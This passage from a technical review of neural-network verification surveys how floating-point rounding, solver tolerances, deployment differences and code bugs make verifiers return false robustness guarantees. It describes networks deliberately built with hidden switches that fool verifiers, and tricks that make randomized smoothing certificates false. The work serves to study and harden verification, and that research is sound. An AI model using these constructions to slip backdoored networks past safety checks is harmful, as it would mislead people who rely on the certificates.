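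Zombori and colleagues ran MIPVerify with three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source GLPK, on 8,500 versions of a small network of this kind. All three gave the wrong answer every time. The huge weights would make the simplest version easy to spot, but the paper shows that a designer can disguise them. MIPVerify gave wrong answers on the disguised networks nearly as often.

They then used the neuron as a hidden switch in a classifier of handwritten digits. A faint mark in one corner of the image turns the switch on, and the network then adds one to the digit it would have reported. The mark is within the permitted perturbation of every test image, so the network is not robust on any of them. MIPVerify reported counterexamples for only 4.38% of the images, the same figure Tjeng and colleagues had published for the classifier without the switch.

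Ordinary attacks found the hidden behaviour that the verifier had missed. Projected gradient descent found it on more than 30% of the images, and another attack on more than 90%. When Zombori and colleagues made the mark more complicated, however, both attacks' success rates fell below 3%, the same as on the original network. Testing is therefore a useful check on a verifier, but it can't replace a sound verifier.

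They also tried four other verifiers. These tests were brief, and not every program could read both networks:

| Verifier | Small network | Digit classifier with hidden switch |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | correct | could not run |
| Neurify | false "holds" for large regions | false "holds" on all 1,000 images |
| nnenum | false "holds" after a small change to the network | false "holds" on 180 of 980 images |
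| RefinePoly | could not run | false "holds" on 33 of 980 images |

ReluVal works with intervals and rounds outward, but only by a fixed amount, and Zombori and colleagues suspected that a network designed against it would fool it. Neurify's result may be due to a bug, since some of its bounds were infinite or undefined. RefinePoly combines DeepPoly, a bounding method that accounts for rounding, with a mixed-integer solver that does not. The solver probably caused RefinePoly's result, since one unsound component can make the whole verifier unsound.

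The proposed defence is to change every weight at random by about one part in a billion before verification. This has little effect on an ordinary network. The digit classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%, and MIPVerify's results did not change on any test image. But the two huge terms in the designed neuron no longer cancel, and they leave a remainder of roughly ten million or more, far larger than the 1. If the remainder is positive, the neuron is strongly on and the verifier can detect it. If it is negative, the neuron is off for every input and the hidden switch no longer works.

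Each outcome has a probability of about 50%, so ten independent random changes would all fail to expose the switch about once in a thousand times. Approving and deploying the changed network instead of the original is simpler, because the switch is then either visible or dead. In the large classifier, however, when the switch survived the change, MIPVerify found a counterexample for only 98.3% of the test images and returned a false "holds" for the rest. The defence also works only against this trick. Zombori and colleagues expected that others exist, and pointed out that running the verifier at higher precision than the network would just let a designer exploit the difference the other way round.

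### Certificates that output a safe radius

The verifiers discussed so far take a perturbation size and return an answer. Other methods instead return a radius R within which the classification cannot change. An error in R alone can make the certificate false.

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which computes a score w·x + b and chooses a class by its sign. The decision boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero, and the distance from x to this surface is

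R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w. In exact arithmetic, this is the largest safe radius possible. There is no slack at all, so any rounding error that increases R makes the certificate false.

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for counterexamples inside computed radii. They moved from x straight towards the boundary, as far as the computed radius, and then tried the neighbouring floating-point numbers. For one classifier, the certified radius around an image of a digit was 333.6087764918925, but they found a misclassified image at a distance of 333.6087764918924.

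In such a case, the measured distance might be slightly too small. Jin and colleagues therefore counted successes in two ways for linear classifiers, once using the distance computed in ordinary floating point and once using a guaranteed upper bound on the true distance. For neural networks, they used only the floating-point distance. They found a misclassified image just beyond the boundary and asked a verifier whether the network was robust up to that image's distance, for which the correct answer is always no.

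| Classifier and method | Success, ordinary distance | Success, guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, formula for R | about 50% | about 5% |
| 45 linear classifiers of digits, formula for R | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Network with 1 hidden neuron, β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden neurons, mixed-integer solver | 15.83% | not tested |
| The same size, hidden weights kept positive, mixed-integer solver | 60.76% | not tested |

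All these figures should be zero. The rate for random classifiers is 50% because rounding makes the radius too large about half the time. The high rates for the mixed-integer solver probably come more from its tolerances than from rounding. Jin and colleagues approached the boundary in steps of 10⁻⁵, so most of their images should have been much further past it than rounding in the sixteenth digit could explain.

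These attacks work on unmodified test images, which makes them more realistic than attacks on darkened images. The practical harm is small, though, because an image at the edge of the certified radius is hardly more dangerous than one just outside it. The proposed fix computes R with outward rounding and reports the lower end of the resulting interval. This reduced the attack success rate to zero for the random linear classifiers under both distance measures, but it was not tested on neural networks.

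### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing produces radius certificates for networks far too large for the methods discussed so far. It treats the network as a black box. The program adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and reports the class with the most votes. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, not to the network itself.

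Suppose the noise in every pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network assigns a class to a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. If the image moves by a distance d, the share can fall. It falls fastest if a flat boundary at right angles to the movement separates the class from the others, and in that worst case it becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

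where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This stays above one half as long as d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p), which is therefore the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, it is 1.16. The argument makes no assumptions about the network, so its size doesn't matter.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from a sample, usually of 100,000 noisy copies. From the labels the network gives these copies, the program calculates a lower confidence bound, which exceeds the true p with a probability of at most 0.001, and uses this bound in the formula. This adds a second one-sided guarantee, which is statistical. An unlucky sample may make the radius too large in at most one run in a thousand, but there is no limit on how often the radius may be too small. Over 10,000 images, this allows about ten false certificates on average, and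 the user can't tell which ones. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the bound on p is only 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) showed that rounding can break this certificate by much more than one part in a thousand. When a computer adds noise to a number, it rounds the sum, and the last digits of the result can reveal the original number. The paper gives a one-line classifier that checks whether its input, a single number, could be the rounded sum of 210/255 and another number. Every noisy copy of 210/255 passes the check, so smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 around it. The number 0 is within that radius, at a distance of 0.82, but only 46% of its noisy copies pass, so the smoothed classifier assigns it to the other class.

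The certificate relies on two nearby images having mostly the same noisy copies. In floating-point arithmetic, they may have almost none in common. For many pixels, there is at least a 1% chance that a noisy value could not have come from a slightly different starting value. If this holds for half of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that a noisy copy of one image could also be a noisy copy of the other is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 in 10 million. The votes at one image therefore need not carry any information about the votes at its neighbour.

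Voráček and Hein used this effect to build a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, sorted into two classes. Smoothing certified every image at a radius of 3, yet every image had a counterexample within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could use such a classifier to pass an official test on known images, and compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected that they were in a laboratory and reduced their emissions.

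The repair draws each noisy pixel value directly as a whole number instead of adding floating-point noise to the image. This works because pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the noisy values can be rounded to whole numbers too. The program calculates the probability of each rounded value to high precision in advance, then uses random integers to draw from these probabilities, without computing a normal variable. The method assumes only a source of fair random bits. For 100,000 noisy copies of a large image, the probability that every pixel is drawn correctly is above 0.999996. Rounding inside the network doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because the theorem holds for any function, including one that rounds, as long as the network's output does not depend on earlier inputs.

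The repair adds little computation time if the program uses the same noise for all the images. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image then takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82, but an unlucky sample affects many images at once. Fresh noise for each image raises the time to 31.70 seconds. On 500 CIFAR-10 images and an ordinary network, the old and new methods certified shares that differed by at most 0.4 percentage points at every radius tested. So Voráček and Hein found no evidence that rounding had corrupted certificates for ordinary networks. For their one-line classifier, the new method certifies a radius of only 0.6, so the certified region correctly excludes the point 0.

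Jin and colleagues had reported that their search also defeats smoothing on ordinary networks, with a success rate of up to 21.11%. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this and suggested that sampling was the cause. The certificate concerns the vote over all possible noise, but the attack only checked whether a finite sample had voted for the wrong class. It also tried 1,000 candidates per image, so some were likely to lose a vote by chance. The attack's own figures support this explanation, because a larger sample reduces chance errors but not rounding errors. At the highest noise level, success fell from 21.11% with 100 noisy copies to 4.79% with 10,000, and it fell at every other noise level too.

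### Does a safety margin help?

Jia and Rinard consider and reject the obvious repair, which is to prove slightly more than is needed, as do Jin and colleagues. If the user wants robustness for perturbations of 0.09999, the verifier would prove it for 0.1 so that the difference absorbs the rounding error. A program that outputs a radius could likewise subtract a small constant from it.

Rounding errors affect the network's scores, but the margin is a distance between inputs, so the margin needed to cover an error depends on how steeply the scores change. If the right class's lead shrinks by only 0.001 per unit of distance near the boundary, an error of 10⁻⁶ in the score corresponds to a distance of 10⁻³, which is a hundred times the gap between 0.09999 and 0.1. Requiring a minimum score instead of a minimum distance would not help much, because a designer can multiply all the scores by a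 large constant, and the errors grow with them.

Rounding can cause a large error in the radius computed for a linear classifier. Suppose the score is x1 + x2 − 2²⁴ and the input is (2²⁴, 3). The true score is 3 and the true radius is 3/√2, about 2.12. In binary32, 2²⁴ + 3 rounds to 2²⁴ + 4, so the computed score is 4 and the computed radius is about 2.83, a third too large. The point (2²⁴ − 2, 1.4) has a negative score, both in exact arithmetic and in binary32, and is 2.56 from the input, so it would lie inside the computed radius even after subtracting 0.1. Jin and colleagues also report that they could construct classifiers with counterexamples inside R − 0.1. In another of their examples, the error in R grows to about 1,000, but R is above 10¹⁶, so a relative margin of one part in a billion would easily cover it. A relative margin fails only when large terms nearly cancel, as they do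 in the binary32 example.

A modest margin seems to be enough in practice for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a method that is already conservative. A Lipschitz constant L limits how much the correct class's lead can change per unit of distance, so a network is robust within distance ε if the lead exceeds L·ε. Because L has to cover the steepest part of the whole network, the method usually requires a much larger lead than necessary. The certifier that Murray attacked also computes with exact fractions, so the only rounding was in the network itself.

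Murray found counterexamples for three ordinary image classifiers, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii that people actually use, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search around every certified test image found none. Murray then altered the networks by adding large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic. This increased the rounding errors about a million times and left the certificates practically unchanged:

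| Altered classifier | Certified test images with a counterexample | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 24 | 0.25% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 370 | 7.9% |

The altered digit classifier still labelled 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, a drop too small to suggest a problem. The true number of false certificates may be higher, since the search can miss some.

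A margin works if it is calculated for the network in question. Murray derives an upper limit on the rounding error that holds for every input in the region and requires the lead to exceed L·ε by at least that much. This allowance is on average 8% of L·ε for a 62-class classifier of handwritten letters and digits, but 109% for the CIFAR-10 network, where it is larger than the allowance for the perturbation. The actual errors are much smaller than these worst-case limits, but a fixed percentage that is safe for every network would have to be so large that many certificates would be lost.

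### Current verifiers

The attacks on MIPVerify, Neurify and the others targeted versions from 2021 or earlier, and some of those programs have since fallen out of use. However, according to Murray, most leading verifiers still assume exact real arithmetic both in the network and in their own computations. These include α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NeVer2 and NNV.

Rounding still leads verifiers to wrong answers. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) ran several current verifiers on SAT-ReLU, a benchmark from the 2025 competition, and report false results that they attribute to rounding. Their experiments are preliminary, and they compared the verifiers with their own solver, JET, which rounds outward on a graphics card. However, the verifiers are recent, the benchmark is public, and nobody designed its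 networks to exploit a particular solver's rounding.

Some tools account for rounding, but often only in part. Tsao and Talbot point out that PyRAT rounds outward on a CPU but not on a GPU, because PyTorch offers no control over the rounding direction there. Other tools compute sound bounds but pass the hard cases to a mixed-integer solver, the same combination that failed in RefinePoly. Software verifiers can check a network's actual floating-point code, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that they scale poorly to large networks, and that practitioners therefore verify infinite-precision models instead or only run tests.

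When a verifier soundly accounts for rounding, the number of images it can prove robust depends largely on floating-point precision. Murray measured this for GPUPoly, the graphics-card version of DeepPoly, which accounts for rounding in the network as well as in its own bounds. In binary64, it proved as many images robust as it would have in exact arithmetic. In binary32, the format in which most of these networks run, the share of digit images that were both correctly classified and proved robust fell from 97.09% to 90.46%. On the other four data sets, the share was 0.02% or less, compared with between 41% and 75% in exact arithmetic.

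## When the deployed network differs from the verified one

A verifier that rounds every bound outward, or computes with exact fractions, avoids the errors in its own arithmetic that caused MIPVerify to give wrong results, but it can still approve a network that fails in use. Its proof concerns a function on real numbers, while the machine runs a program whose results also depend on the number format and the order of the additions. Szász and colleagues argue that a malicious designer can make this difference arbitrarily large, and that no verifier they know of fully accounts for it.

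### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier has *theoretical soundness* if its "holds" answers are always true of the network as a function on exact real numbers. It has *practical soundness* if those answers are always true of the network as the machine computes it. Practical soundness therefore depends on the deployment environment, including the number format, hardware, software libraries and order of operations.

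In some environments the order changes from run to run, for example when parallel threads add their partial results in whatever order they finish. Szász and colleagues therefore let r(x) stand for the set of all outputs that have any chance of occurring for the input x. If the environment is deterministic, r(x) contains a single output. The *deployed verification problem* is to prove that

for every x in C that the machine can represent, and every z in r(x), z > 0.

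The usual problem is to decide whether h(x) > 0 for every real x in C. The deployed version covers only the inputs that the machine's number format can store, but it covers every output that any permitted order of operations could produce. Neither answer implies the other, because a counterexample on real numbers may lie between two representable inputs, and rounding may push a slightly positive output to zero or below.

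When the order of addition varies between runs, running the network on a counterexample is also a weaker check, because one run shows only one member of r(x). An output that breaks the condition proves that the property fails, but a correct output doesn't rule out a violation on that input, because the next run may add the same numbers in a different order.

### An interval that misses the machine's result

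Szász and colleagues need only three constants to show the problem: 1, 1 and 2^53, added in binary64. From 2^53 upwards, neighbouring binary64 numbers are 2 apart, so 2^53 + 1 lies exactly halfway between two of them. The standard rule rounds such a tie to the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0, which here is 2^53. The order of the additions then decides the result:

- (2^53 + 1) + 1 gives 2^53, because rounding removes each 1 in turn.
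- (1 + 1) + 2^53 gives 2^53 + 2, which is exact.

Suppose a verifier uses outward-rounded intervals and follows the second order. Every intermediate sum is representable, so no rounding occurs and the final interval contains only the true sum, 2^53 + 2. The verifier is theoretically sound, but a machine that uses the first order gets 2^53, which is outside the interval. If the next step subtracts 2^53, the verifier proves that the result is 2, but the machine returns 0.

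If the verifier follows the first order instead, the first addition gives [2^53, 2^53 + 2] and the second gives [2^53, 2^53 + 4], which contains both results.

An interval computed by adding terms in a given order always contains the floating-point result of adding them in that order. Szász and colleagues prove this by induction over the additions. Suppose the machine's values x and y lie in the verifier's intervals, whose lower ends are a and b. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the machine's rounded x + y is at least a + b rounded the same way. That is at least a + b rounded down, which is the verifier's new lower end. The same reasoning works for the upper end.

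Interval bound propagation is therefore practically sound if the machine always uses one known order and the verifier follows it in the same number format. If the machine may use any order, the verifier can still get valid bounds by computing the lower bound in the order that produces the smallest result and the upper bound in the order that produces the largest. Bounds computed in an arbitrary order are not guaranteed to be valid, as the three constants show.

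Tighter methods have the same weakness. When the inputs are constants, CROWN and DeepPoly have nothing to relax, and a careful implementation of either evaluates the sum with intervals. DeepZ, a related method, widens the interval at every addition to allow for rounding in the network. Szász and colleagues show that this widening can be insufficient by summing nine 1s and 2^53. Adding from the smallest number up gives a lower bound of about 2^53 + 4, even after the widening. A machine that starts with 2^53 loses all nine 1s to rounding and returns 2^53, which is below that bound.

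### Can a verifier find the worst order?

Sorting the numbers before adding them does not always give the smallest result. With the three constants, adding from the largest down gives the smallest result and adding from the smallest up does not. But with 2^53 and three copies of 1.25, Szász and colleagues get 2^53 + 6 from the largest down and 2^53 + 4 from the smallest up.

Outward rounding would still cover the smaller result in this case, because rounding each sum down gives a lower bound of 2^53. It fails for the numbers 2^53 − 1, 5 and 2. When they are added from largest to smallest, every sum is exact, so the interval contains only 2^53 + 6. A machine that adds the 2 before the 5 gets 2^53 after the first addition, because the tie rounds down, and 2^53 + 4 after the second.

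Trying every order is infeasible for long sums, since even ten numbers can be grouped in more than 34 million ways. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the smallest or largest result is NP-hard, but they don't prove it. They cite a theorem that the similar problem of finding the order that minimises the worst-case error is NP-hard when a sum mixes positive and negative numbers.

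Even if they are right, a sound verifier doesn't need the exact extreme. It needs a number that is certainly beyond it, and such numbers take little computation. The allowance for rounding that Murray adds to Lipschitz certificates rests on a standard bound of this sort. In whatever order a machine adds n products, and if no number becomes too large or too small for the format, the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most

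((1 + u)^n − 1) · (the sum of the products' absolute values),

where u is 2^−53 for binary64 and 2^−24 for binary32. For the three constants this is about 3, so the verifier would allow anything from about 2^53 − 1 to 2^53 + 5, which includes the 2^53 that the interval missed. Murray's machine-checked proof covers only left-to-right addition, but the bound itself is a textbook result for any order.

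Practical soundness therefore requires a looser bound, and how much looser depends on the number format. For a neuron with 784 inputs in binary32, the factor in front is about 0.00005. In half precision, a 16-bit format, u is 2^−11, so n·u is already 1.5 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. Murray's certifier could not prove any image robust in half precision on any of the networks tested.

### Ten verifier configurations

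To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that its behaviour depends on the environment and not on the image. In the intended environment, it labels 98.11% of the test images correctly. In the wrong one, every label shifts by one and accuracy falls to 0.11%. The few images still labelled correctly are ones that the original network got wrong and the shift happens to correct.

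They built versions that react to the number format and three that react to the order of additions. They ran those three in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries (PyTorch and Flux), a processor or a graphics card, and batches of 1 or 10 images. Then they tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly and three versions of β-CROWN, on the networks. A configuration passed if it no longer reported any of the first 100 test images as robust.

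| Altered network | Faulty in exact arithmetic? | Where accuracy collapsed | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to precision | no, with one exception | in the format the verifier did not use | 0 of 10 |
| Reacts to order, easiest | yes | 5 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |
| Reacts to order, intermediate | no | 1 of 8 environments | 4 of 10 |
| Reacts to order, hardest | no | 0 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |

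For the precision networks, the verifiers reported 94 to 97 of the 100 images as robust, the same as for the unaltered classifier. Most of these answers are true of the real-number function, so they violate only practical soundness. The exception is the 32-bit version of β-CROWN, which was given a network that fails in 64-bit arithmetic and whose design implies that it also fails in exact arithmetic. Its "holds" answers therefore violated theoretical soundness too, which is unsurprising because the program ignores rounding.

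The perfect score on the easiest order network is less impressive than it looks, because that network is faulty in exact arithmetic and any theoretically sound verifier must detect the fault. Two of the programs, MIPVerify and MN-BaB, also happened to add the numbers in an order that triggered the fault during verification, so the network they were checking misclassified everything.

All four configurations that passed on the intermediate network belong to ERAN, the software package that contains DeepPoly and DeepZ. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck. ERAN's intervals are a little wider, and its order of additions may differ from the usual one, so its bounds happened to include the faulty value. The methods don't guarantee this, and on the hardest network all four failed, as did the others.

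The hardest network worked correctly in all eight environments. Szász and colleagues still count the "holds" answers as wrong, on the grounds that some possible order of addition would trigger the fault and that nobody can easily list the orders a complex system might use. This is reasonable when the order is unknown, but the same answers would have been right for a machine known to add in one of the orders that worked.

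The altered networks contain very large weights, which Szász and colleagues say would be obvious to anyone who looked. Their experiment shows, as intended, that the verifiers' guarantees don't extend to deployment. But it provides little evidence of how often the deployed and verified networks differ when nobody has deliberately altered them.

### How much ordinary classifiers vary

A verifier could follow the machine's order of operations if that order were available, but it usually isn't. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX, the standard file format for giving networks to verifiers, does not record it. The software that runs the network may also merge layers or choose among several algorithms for the same layer.

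The effect on a typical image is tiny. In an example from Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, a network labels a picture as a shirt with confidence 0.98742348 on two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on an AMD processor. They also searched for an image on the boundary between two classes. The network labelled that image "shirt" with confidence 0.50000011 on the Intel processors and "coat" on the AMD processor.

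These small differences are common. Schlögl and colleagues ran image classifiers on 75 combinations of hardware, and the same network given the same input produced up to 26 different outputs. Each CPU gave the same results every time, but results varied between CPUs, mainly because they differ in how many numbers they can add at once and in how many cores share the work. On graphics cards, results changed between runs in 39 of 99 tests.

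A single Nvidia P100 card produced four different outputs in 33 runs on the same image. The cause was the way the software chooses algorithms, not a race between threads. Before the first image, the software times several algorithms for each convolution layer and keeps the fastest, and a moment of heavy traffic inside the computer can change which one is fastest. A TensorFlow setting prevents this by always taking the first available algorithm, but different cards support different algorithms, so two cards can still produce different outputs. Similarly, *CertiSum* (2026) notes that fixing the order of additions makes results repeatable, but two implementations that fix different orders can still produce different results.

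More recent comparisons show variation on other hardware too. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared 87,840 models across accelerators from several makers. One operation gave the same result every time on Nvidia hardware but three different results in 10,000 identical runs on AMD hardware.

Knowing the order of the additions may not be enough on modern graphics cards. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), software controls how the large blocks of a matrix multiplication are combined, but circuits called tensor cores fix the order inside the smallest blocks. *Hawkeye* (2026) reconstructed what these circuits do on one generation of Nvidia cards. They line up a group of products, cut off the digits that don't fit, add the group, and only then convert the result to the output format. The interval proof assumes standard rounding after each addition of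 two numbers, so it doesn't apply here without changes, whichever order the verifier follows.

### Language models

Nobody has proved properties of large language models with the verifiers discussed here, but these models show how far small numerical differences can grow. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four language models in twelve configurations, combining two types of graphics card, two or four cards, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 questions. The models always chose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so in exact arithmetic each model would have given the same answers in every configuration.

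The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, across the twelve configurations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. BF16 and FP16 are 16-bit formats that store 7 and 10 binary digits after the leading 1, respectively, and FP32 is binary32.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
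| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

A deviation of 9 points on a 30-problem test is nearly three problems, so the small test exaggerates the effect. On a set of 500 problems, the same model varied by only about 1 point in BF16. The generated text changed far more than the scores. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises the finding that the reasoning models' answers diverged on almost every problem, within about the first 100 tokens.

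Yuan and colleagues trace this to near-ties between the most probable next words. In one example, one configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the most probable word changed. Once a different word is in the text, every later word depends on it. The two models that write out long chains of reasoning have many such near-ties and take many steps, which helps explain why they vary most.

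Users often have no control over the configuration. An analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found that answers from online services vary mainly because the load on the server varies. The service processes each request in a batch with other people's, so the load affects the batch size, which affects the order of additions and can change the answer. The company's modified software makes results independent of batch size but slows matrix multiplication by about 20%, and results still differ between types of graphics card.

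Lower precision can reduce the number of different outputs a network produces across machines. When Schlögl and colleagues converted an image classifier from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, the number of different outputs across a set of processors fell from nine to three. A coarser format has fewer values, so more machines produce the same one, but outputs that do differ are further apart.

### How much this matters without an attacker

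The difference between the deployed and verified networks probably matters little for image classifiers that run in binary32 and that nobody has tampered with. A deployment can break a proved property only if rounding shifts the output by more than the margin by which the property holds. Schlögl and colleagues report that the deviations they observed rarely changed the label of a natural image. Murray's search found no misclassified image within the usual radii of any certified test image, which also suggests that the effect is small. But the search covered dense networks running with standard rounding of every operation, so it is weaker evidence about graphics cards with tensor cores.

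A user who relies on the margin has to know its size, which a result of "holds" doesn't give, since a branch-and-bound verifier may have proved only that the output exceeds 10^−9. For the example network, the user could ask for a proof of y > 0.5 instead of y > 0, so that y > 0 would still hold under any deviation smaller than 0.5. Like Murray's allowance, this approach requires a sound limit on the deviation, which measurements on a few machines can suggest but not prove.

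Near-ties are the exception, because the hardware can decide the label when two classes score almost equally. Any classifier has some inputs like this. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) describes how, for medical images, a numerical difference is harmless when the leading class is far ahead and becomes visible when it changes which class leads. A robustness proof with a sufficient margin rules out near-ties in the region it covers, but it does not protect an image that the verifier could not certify.

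Feedback also matters, as the language models show. A controller's output affects its next input too. But if a Lyapunov proof shows that V decreases by a clear margin at each step outside the excluded ball, a small error in the force will not stop V from decreasing there.

An untrustworthy supplier can provide a network that passes accuracy tests on one machine and verification in real arithmetic but fails on the customer's hardware. Someone other than the supplier can also be the attacker. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) crafted inputs that an unmodified network classifies differently depending on which mathematical library runs it.

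## Program bugs and how false claims are detected

A verifier is a program, and a mistake in its code can produce a false "holds" on any hardware and at any precision. Suppose an implementation of interval bound propagation omits an absolute value in the first layer and computes the new radius as W·r instead of |W|·r. In the example network, y = 3 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), the radius of x1 − x2 is then 1 − 1 = 0 instead of 2, and the program treats the second ReLU as always 0. Its interval for y is [1, 3]. This happens to be the true range, whereas the correct algorithm gives the wider interval [−1, 3], so the bug looks like an improvement in a test on this network. But if the second ReLU had a weight of 2, the network would output −1 at the point (1, −1), and the faulty program would still report a minimum of 1 and return "holds".

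When a bug makes the bounds too loose, the tool proves fewer properties, and its developers look for the cause. They have little reason to look for a bug that makes the bounds too tight, because the tool then answers "holds" more often and in less time. Running the network reveals the resulting false "holds" answers only if someone already has a counterexample.

### The vision transformer benchmark

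In VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches and compute how much each patch should influence the others, using products and exponentials that are harder to bound than ReLUs. According to Zhou and colleagues, no participant could find a counterexample to any of the properties. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver it called.

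The α,β-CROWN team built the benchmark in a way that made such an error almost impossible to catch. According to Ladner and colleagues, the team started from CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation of 1/255, then discarded every image for which a strong attack found a counterexample and every image that simple CROWN-style bounds could prove robust. This left only hard cases, as intended, but hardly any in which another tool could contradict a false "holds". The team now warns that the benchmark may not reveal soundness problems.

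### Networks with hidden counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to close this gap. It contains properties that are certainly false, because the researchers trained a counterexample into each network, but that look true to the attacks verifiers usually try first. The networks are small, with 10, 25 or 75 inputs and two classes, and the data are random numbers. For each network, the construction has four steps:

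1. Draw 20 random inputs, give each a random label, and surround each with a box of radius ε, where ε is 0.2 or 0.5.
2. In ten of the boxes, choose a point near a corner, where every input differs from the centre by at least 98% of ε, and give that point the wrong label.
3. Train the network to misclassify the ten planted points and to classify everything else in the 20 boxes correctly.
4. Attack the finished network much harder than a verifier normally would, and discard every planted point whose box yields a counterexample.

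The two aims of the third step conflict, and ordinary training fails to reconcile them, so Zhou and colleagues needed two adjustments. The first changes the loss at the planted point. A standard loss would keep pushing up the wrong class's score there, which would make the surrounding area easier for an attack to find, so their loss stops rewarding the wrong class once it leads by 0.01. The second adjustment keeps the latest 300 attack points for each box and trains the network to be correct on all of them, because training on a new attack point tended to undo what the network had learned from earlier ones. When the program kept only the newest point, none of the planted counterexamples in the four settings tested stayed hidden.

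The final attacks, which included projected gradient descent with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, failed to find 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues measured, the counterexamples were on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 away from a correctly classified point. The benchmark also includes the 260 boxes without a planted counterexample, so a developer can't assume that every property is false.

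They tested four verifiers, one of them in two versions. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each ran twice, once splitting on neuron states and once on inputs. For each tool, the table counts false "holds" answers only on the networks where that tool gave at least one.

| Verifier | Networks affected | False "holds" |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 2 with average pooling | 10 of 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | the same 2 | 7 of 10 |
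| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | the same 2 | 10 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | the same 2 | 4 of 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 1 with tanh, 2 vision transformers | 29 of 30 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | none | 0 |
| PyRAT | none | 0 |

The Marabou result confirms the 2023 failure on properties whose answers are known. Marabou's developers suspect the error comes from how Marabou interacts with the part of Gurobi that handles quadratic problems, but nobody has identified the exact cause. No false claims have been found in the 2024 version, but it no longer accepts vision transformers, so it has been tested on fewer networks.

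A clean record on SoundnessBench is also weaker evidence than it seems. A tool that always returns "unknown" would have one, and PyRAT proved at most a quarter of the ordinary properties on any of the convolutional designs. Zhou and colleagues measured the benchmark's sensitivity by putting deliberate bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. One bug made the programs discard a random share of the boxes that branch and bound creates, which is a serious error because any of those boxes could contain the counterexample. On the four networks they tried, no false "holds" appeared until the programs were discarding at least 38% of the boxes. This is probably because each split creates two boxes, so if fewer than half are discarded, the list keeps growing and the program runs out of time before returning a result. A second bug, which shrank the bounds towards the values at the centre of the box, went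 undetected until it had removed at least 26% of their width. SoundnessBench therefore catches gross errors on properties that a tool can finish checking, but it could easily miss a subtle error.

### A bug that two tools shared

The false answers from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in how auto_LiRPA, the library both programs use to compute bounds, handled average pooling. An average-pooling layer slides a window over the image and replaces the values inside it with their mean. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. On a row of five pixels, a window three pixels wide covers pixels 1–3, 2–4 and 3–5 if it moves one pixel at a time, but only pixels 1–3 if it moves by three. When a network's windows overlapped, the library produced wrong bounds without warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases, and both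 verifiers adopted the fix.

Before that, an engineer could have run both tools on a network with overlapping windows and wrongly trusted the result because they agreed. Agreement is good evidence only if the tools are unlikely to fail together, and many share components. According to the teams' own descriptions in the 2026 competition report, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, also uses auto_LiRPA. Six of the thirteen tools can call Gurobi, the solver suspected in the Marabou case, and n2v is a Python rewrite of NNV by largely the same team.

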